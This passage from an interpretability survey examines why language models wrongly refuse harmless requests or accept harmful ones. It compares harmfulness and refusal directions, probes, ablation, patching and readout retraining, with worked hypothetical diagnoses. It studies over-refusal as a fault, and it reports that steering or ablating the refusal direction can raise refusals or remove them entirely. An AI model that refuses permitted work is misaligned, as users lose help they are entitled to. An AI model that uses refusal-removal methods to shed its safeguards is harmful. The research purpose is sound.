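At the end of the instruction, the model's internal states for harmless requests it wrongly refused tended to resemble those for harmless requests it accepted. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmful requests it refused. For harmful requests it wrongly accepted, the states first resembled those for refused harmful requests and then those for accepted harmless ones. The earlier states therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness, and the later ones the decision to refuse.

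Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction to the states for harmless requests made the models refuse them. To tell the two directions apart, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". They summarize the typical replies as follows.

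| Request | No steering | Steering harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness and refusal directions both raise refusals, but only the harmfulness direction also raises judgments of harm, which is good evidence that the two have different effects.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. In this task, "No" means that the request is harmless, but it can also express refusal. The refusal direction produced "No" for both harmless and harmful requests, so it may have made that word more likely regardless of the model's judgment. Reversing the instructions so that "No" meant harmful would help distinguish an effect on the word from an effect on the judgment.

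The harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, which is consistent with their representing different things. But they were also computed at different token positions, and the state at the last token of an instruction partly reflects which token it is. If the harmful requests tend to be commands and the harmless ones questions, the harmfulness direction could partly reflect the presence of a question mark. Computing both directions at both positions, from requests with matched endings, would remove this confound.

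Later work has mostly adopted the distinction rather than tested it. *HARC* (2026) extracts the two directions in the same way, using 300 harmful requests from one collection and 300 harmless ones from another, and develops a training method that links them. Because the requests come from separate collections, the directions may again reflect style as well as harm.

Maruyama and Pace's exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, which carries an automated rejection notice from the forum LessWrong, offers a partial check. Their harmfulness directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 even near the start of OLMo 3's training, when the model had learned almost nothing. After they reworded the test requests, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the directions had relied partly on vocabulary. Steering the finished model toward harmfulness could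 make it refuse almost every request, but steering it away only modestly lowered its refusal rate from 32%, so something besides harmfulness must contribute to refusals.

### What this suggests about a false refusal

When a model refuses a harmless request, Zhao and colleagues' results best support the explanation that the model represents the request as harmless but doesn't use that representation when deciding whether to refuse. The model's internal state at the end of the instruction tends to mark such requests as harmless.

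A badly placed criterion could also produce similar results. A wrongly refused request might be closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one and still look slightly more harmful than most harmless requests. A model with a very low criterion would refuse it even while reading the representation correctly. Comparing the harmfulness scores of refused and accepted harmless requests would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the refused requests score higher, the criterion is the more likely fault. If the scores are the same, something other than represented harm, such as violent wording that affects the later state, must cause the refusals.

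Zhao and colleagues also built a safety filter, Latent Guard, that classifies requests directly from the earlier state. With Qwen2, it was 75% accurate on harmful prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. The filter also did well on harmless requests that the models had refused. Such a filter suits models that represent harmfulness but don't use that information when deciding whether to refuse. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests, so those models may still recognize harm when they fail to refuse.

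### Why no safety subspace appeared

Ponkshe and colleagues seem to contradict both studies, because they found no set of directions specific to safety. Besides finding the trade-off between harmfulness and mathematics, they compared the weight changes from safety training, training on harmful answers and training on mathematics. If safety had its own region of the weights, safety training and harmful training should both have changed that region, in opposite ways, and the main directions of their changes should have overlapped most. Instead, the changes from harmful training generally overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from safety training. They also found no safety region when they analyzed each layer separately.

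The results are compatible with those of Orgad and colleagues because the two groups looked for different things. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the main directions of change across whole weight matrices. A set containing one in every 100,000 weights would contribute almost nothing to these directions, even if the model depended on it to produce harmful content. Three of the five models Ponkshe and colleagues tested were also small Qwen 2.5 models, and Orgad and colleagues found a clean separation in that family only at 14 billion parameters and above.

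Ponkshe and colleagues tested internal states at the last token of the model's response, whereas Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction. A separate direction for harm could also exist even if the main directions of variation overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason to doubt defenses that filter out the main directions of safety training, but they don't show that harm recognition is entangled with everything else a model has learned.

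## In what order should the tests be run?

Most test results are compatible with two or three of the four faults, so a diagnosis has to combine several tests. The table gives the result expected from each fault in a model whose answers barely separate harmful from harmless requests. A dagger marks a result also expected from at least one other fault in the same row.

| Test | Missing information | Unlearned feature | Unread representation | Entangled representation |
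|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Chance | Separates † | Separates † | Separates † |
| Probe on held-out topics | Chance † | Chance † | Separates † | Separates † |
| Ablation of the feature | Answers unchanged † | Answers unchanged † | Answers unchanged † | Both refusal rates shift |
| Patching in states from a copy that succeeds | No such copy exists | d′ rises † | d′ stays near zero | d′ rises † |
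| Brief retraining of the readout | d′ stays near zero † | d′ stays near zero † | d′ rises † | d′ rises † |
| Side effects of changing the feature | None † | None † | Only on tasks that need the same distinction | On unrelated tasks |

Eighteen of the 24 cells are ties. Ablation alone leaves three of the four faults tied. Steering along the feature would produce the same ties as ablation, so the table shows patching instead. The patching row assumes the later layers can use the inserted states.

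The tests should follow the path from the input to the answer. The text classifier comes first, because a probe's success is hard to interpret without knowing how well the words alone distinguish the cases. The probe comes before ablation, because the researcher needs a working probe to know which direction to ablate. The researcher can measure side effects during the ablation. Retraining comes last because it takes the most work.

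How the answers were scored is worth checking before running any of these tests. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as caught if the model's response contained certain keywords. But the model often gave advice in the third person, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which the keywords missed. A better scoring program raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%, eliminating about half of the apparent misses.

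Their data also show why the input classifier should come before the probe. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that detected only whether a message came from a physician or a patient would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Testing the probe separately on physician-written and patient messages would remove this shortcut.

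### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 80% of 200 harmful questions about medication and 70% of 200 harmless ones, so its d′ is about 0.32. Its decisions are correct 55% of the time, and the best possible threshold would raise this only to about 56%, so a misplaced threshold cannot be the main fault.

A text classifier separates new questions of the same kinds with 93% accuracy. The two kinds of question must therefore differ in their text, which rules out missing information as the cause of failure for most of them. But on drugs absent from its training data, the classifier's accuracy falls to 62%, so it had mostly learned the names of drugs people often misuse.

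A linear probe on the model's middle layers reaches 88% on the same new drugs, while the classifier reaches only 62%. The probe is therefore probably using something more general that the model computes from the text, so it is unlikely that the model failed to learn the feature.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) made this comparison with real models. On kinds of XSTest prompt absent from training, probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier's was 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful.

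In the invented example, a probe trained on shuffled labels scores 52%. With 200 test questions the standard error is about 3.5 points, so this is consistent with chance. The result counts against leaks between the training and test data, but it does not rule out a superficial cue, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to superficial cues as well as to harm. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) addresses this with other controls, including a probe on the model before any training and a probe on the prompt's tokens alone.

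The representation could still be unread or entangled. The researcher next removes the probe's direction from the model's internal states. The table lists two possible outcomes.

| Measurement | Before removal | After removal, ending A | After removal, ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions refused | 80% | 79% | 35% |
| Harmless questions refused | 70% | 71% | 27% |
| d′ | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
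| Accuracy of a new probe for harm | 88% | 51% | 52% |
| Accuracy when asked if a question is harmful | 94% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy on ordinary medical questions | 78% | 77% | 61% |

In ending A, the model's refusals don't depend on the decoded feature. Removing the feature hardly changes them, even though the removal clearly worked, because a new probe no longer finds the feature and the model can no longer identify which questions are harmful. The feature might still have been too weak to affect refusals, so the researcher patches in states from a later checkpoint that succeeds, but d′ rises only to 0.4. The researcher then freezes the layers up to the probe's and trains the later ones on 50 pairs of questions. The model now refuses 90% of harmful questions and 15% of harmless ones, a d′ of about 2.3, which is close to the probe's. Training on 50 pairs with arbitrary labels produces no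 such gain, so the researcher diagnoses an unread representation.

In ending B, both refusals and ordinary medical answers depend on the feature. Removing its direction lowers medical accuracy by 17 points, while removing random directions that do similar overall damage lowers it by only two. The direction may also track how dangerous a drug is. The model needs that information to answer questions about dosage, but it would also make a nurse's question about insulin look harmful. If removing every other candidate direction the researcher tries, at any layer, lowers medical accuracy by a similar amount, an entangled representation is the best explanation.

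Removing a feature can have much smaller side effects than this. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo 3. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgment score barely changed (0.73 with the direction, 0.75 without it).

### How quickly should retraining work?

Retraining is informative only if a model learns to use an existing feature faster than it learns a new one. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) supports this assumption for medical terms and their identifying codes. When a model already had some latent knowledge of certain pairs, it learned no more of them after the tenth pass through the fine-tuning data. It continued to learn other pairs through the twentieth pass.

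The final accuracy does not reveal this difference, and neither does the starting accuracy, because a latent ability can look the same as an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much predictive information the model absorbs during training:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, starting with a loss of one bit per example and finishing at 0.2 bits. If one drops to 0.2 bits after 25 examples, its EDL is 25 × 0.8, or 20 bits. If the other takes 500 examples, its EDL is 400 bits. The first model probably had most of what it needed before training.

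Donoway and colleagues caution that some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format. Training both models on the format beforehand would reduce this effect.

Extra training can also improve an undamaged readout. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) describes small models that run the same layers repeatedly. After a change to the internal computation lowered accuracy, retraining only the readout recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. But retraining also raised accuracy from 57.8% to 67.1% in a condition where the change had no effect. Retraining a copy that already succeeds would show how much gain to expect from extra training alone.

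### When no single fault fits

Suppose the medication questions had instead come in 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless question. In 30 pairs the two texts are identical, in another 30 they concern drugs too new to be in the model's training data, and in the remaining 40 the model represents the difference but does not use it. A text classifier that is 95% accurate whenever the texts differ would score about 82% overall. A probe that is 90% accurate on the last 40 pairs and at chance on the others would score 66%, and retraining the readout could reach about the same accuracy.

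No pair fails because of a single, partly learned feature, although those averages suggest one. Retraining the readout would help with 40 pairs but not the other 60. To find the groups, the researcher can first set aside the pairs with identical texts, then check the probe's accuracy separately for each kind of drug.

A mixture can also occur within one request. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of requests and patched increasingly large parts of OLMo 3's representation of moral content from one request in each pair to the other. The effect on the model's moral judgments kept growing, while the effect on refusals stopped growing at the level of a single direction for harm. The model used most of this representation to judge an act but very little to decide whether to refuse, so neither "read" nor "unread" fully describes the representation. The result may be specific to OLMo 3, because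 a Llama model's refusals depended more broadly on moral content.

### Locating lost evidence in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (August 2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, sort failures by where a model loses the evidence it needs. The evidence may never reach the language model, it may be in the internal state but unavailable for the answer, or it may reach the scores of the answer options, from which a mismatched decision rule then picks the wrong answer. They asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings came from two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D and VESUS, which gave ten combinations of model and collection.

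They compared four accuracies, all measured at the first token of the answer:

- **A_gen:** the answer the model actually gives.
- **A_opt:** the option with the highest score among the four.
- **A_aff:** a trained linear rule that can reweight and shift the option scores.
- **A_state:** a trained linear probe on the whole internal state.

The distance from the answer to the probe then splits exactly into three gaps:

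A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_aff − A_opt) + (A_state − A_aff)

The first gap, which reflects problems such as answers in the wrong format, was practically zero throughout. The other two, the *decision-rule gap* and the *readout-coverage gap*, were positive in all ten combinations. On average, the models' answers were 47.4% accurate and the probes 75.2%. These are four of the five results for CREMA-D:

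| Model | A_gen | A_aff | A_state | Decision-rule gap | Readout-coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% | 19.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% | 7.5 | 36.8 |

Peng and Nuchged then tested both gaps by intervening. To reduce the decision-rule gap, they calculated how strongly a model favored each option on average and shifted the scores to cancel that preference. The shift needed no correct labels and improved the answers in all ten combinations, by 1 to 14 points. To test the readout-coverage gap, they took two recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and replaced part of the model's internal state for one with the same part from the other. Replacing the part that directly sets the option scores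 changed the answer more often than a random replacement did, by 2 to 36 points. Replacing emotion information outside that part exceeded the random replacement by at most about two points, even though a probe could decode that information. This is good evidence of an unread representation, at least for the directions they replaced.

The same measures apply to the invented medication example. The choice between refusing and answering depends on a single difference between option scores, so a linear rule can only move the threshold or reverse the answers. The model's accuracy is 55%, the best threshold reaches 56%, and the probe reaches 88%. The decision-rule gap is therefore 1 percentage point and the readout-coverage gap is 32. These figures would be the same for endings A and B, because the scheme does not measure side effects and so cannot distinguish an unread representation from an entangled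 one.

The scheme also starts too late to show why evidence is missing. A low A_state could mean that the recording lacked the emotion, that the audio components lost it, or that the model never learned the feature. The gaps are also averages, so a mixed case would produce two moderate gaps, and we couldn't tell which errors contributed to which gap. Shifting the scores toward equal use of the options suits a test with nearly equal numbers of each emotion. If only 1% of a model's real requests were harmful, the same correction would make it refuse far too often.

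### Sorting individual omissions

In *Lost with a Map* (September 2026), Dokme and Heck classify individual errors instead. In their study, language models helped simulated users with tasks such as finding a hotel, and wrote a database query for each search. Sometimes a query left out a constraint the user had stated, such as the need for parking.

They took two measurements for each omission. A probe gave the probability p that the model's internal state marked the constraint as active. They also supplied the constraint's name and calculated a margin z, the log-probability of the correct value minus that of its strongest competitor. They then applied these rules in order:

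1. If p is 0.30 or less, the omission is a *Structure* failure.
2. If p is between 0.30 and 0.70, or z is undefined or too close to zero, it is *Ambiguous*.
3. If z favors a wrong value, it is a *Binding* failure.
4. Otherwise it is a *Deployment* failure, in which the model seems to have what it needs but leaves the constraint out.

They tested whether the classes predict anything by adding only the missing constraint's name to the query and letting the model fill in the value.

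| Class | Share of 2,876 omissions by seven models | Repaired in Qwen 7B | Repaired in Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 35% | 48% | 13% |
| Ambiguous | 34% | 55% | 13% |
| Binding | 7% | 13% | 4% |
| Deployment | 24% | 93% | 49% |

Deployment failures were easier to repair than Structure failures in all six models tested, by 36 to 81 points. Dokme and Heck note that the method itself produces part of this difference, since both the margin z and the repair involve supplying the constraint's name. The name cannot explain the whole difference, because the repair supplied it for Structure failures too.

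The order of the rules hides some combinations of failures. If the constraint is inactive and the model also prefers the wrong value, the omission counts only as Structure, although naming the constraint would not repair it. The Structure class also does not distinguish constraints the model did not represent from those the probe failed to detect. Like the speech scheme, this one has no test for entanglement, and it covers only omissions. For errors in which a model used a value the user had since changed, Dokme and Heck blocked the model's access to the old mention, which repaired 17 of 28 such errors in Qwen 7B.

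The Ambiguous class is still an advantage. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), which classifies errors by models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures, has no such class. It labels an error Prior-Override if the model gave the answer it generally favors. It labels any other error Encoded-but-Disconnected if the correct answer ranked first at some middle layer, and Perception Failure otherwise.

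On one benchmark, the correct answer ranked first at a middle layer in 68% to 91% of errors. But this was true of at least 95% of wrong "no" answers and fewer than 5% of wrong "yes" answers. Middle layers that favored "yes" for every picture would produce the same pattern without encoding anything about the picture. Replacing the middle-layer states with those from a correctly answered question corrected at most one in 50 answers. These errors may involve a representation that the model doesn't use or no representation at all, and without an ambiguous category, they must be classified as one or the other.

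Checking error classes against repair results, as Dokme and Heck did, works best when each model has errors of several classes. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes Llama 3's failures as localized and Qwen's as entangled, and reports that steering repaired 12.2% of Llama 3's failures and 7.2% of Qwen's. Because this compares two models, any other difference between them could explain the result.

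### What is possible without internal access

Someone who sees only a model's answers can check the scoring, calculate d′, train a text classifier and add facts that the prompt may lack. They can also ask the model directly whether a question is harmful. Correct answers to that question are evidence against both missing information and an unlearned feature as the cause of the failure. But *Legible Failures* (2026) points out that wrong answers alone cannot show whether a model lacks a representation or has one but does not use it.

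With access to the probabilities of possible answers, a tester can also calculate A_opt, A_aff and Dokme and Heck's margin z, and correct for favored options. Dokme and Heck's repair requires only the ability to set the start of the model's response. Calculating A_state or their p requires probes, which need access to the model's internal states. Ablation, steering and patching also require the ability to change those states during a run.

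Retraining only the readout requires control over which weights change. A customer who can fine-tune a model through a company's service, without access to its weights, could still measure how many examples it needs to learn the discrimination. But the training might also change the early layers, so fast learning would not show that the representation was already there. An outsider could also run the whole sequence of tests on an open model that fails on the same requests, although the closed model may fail for a different reason.
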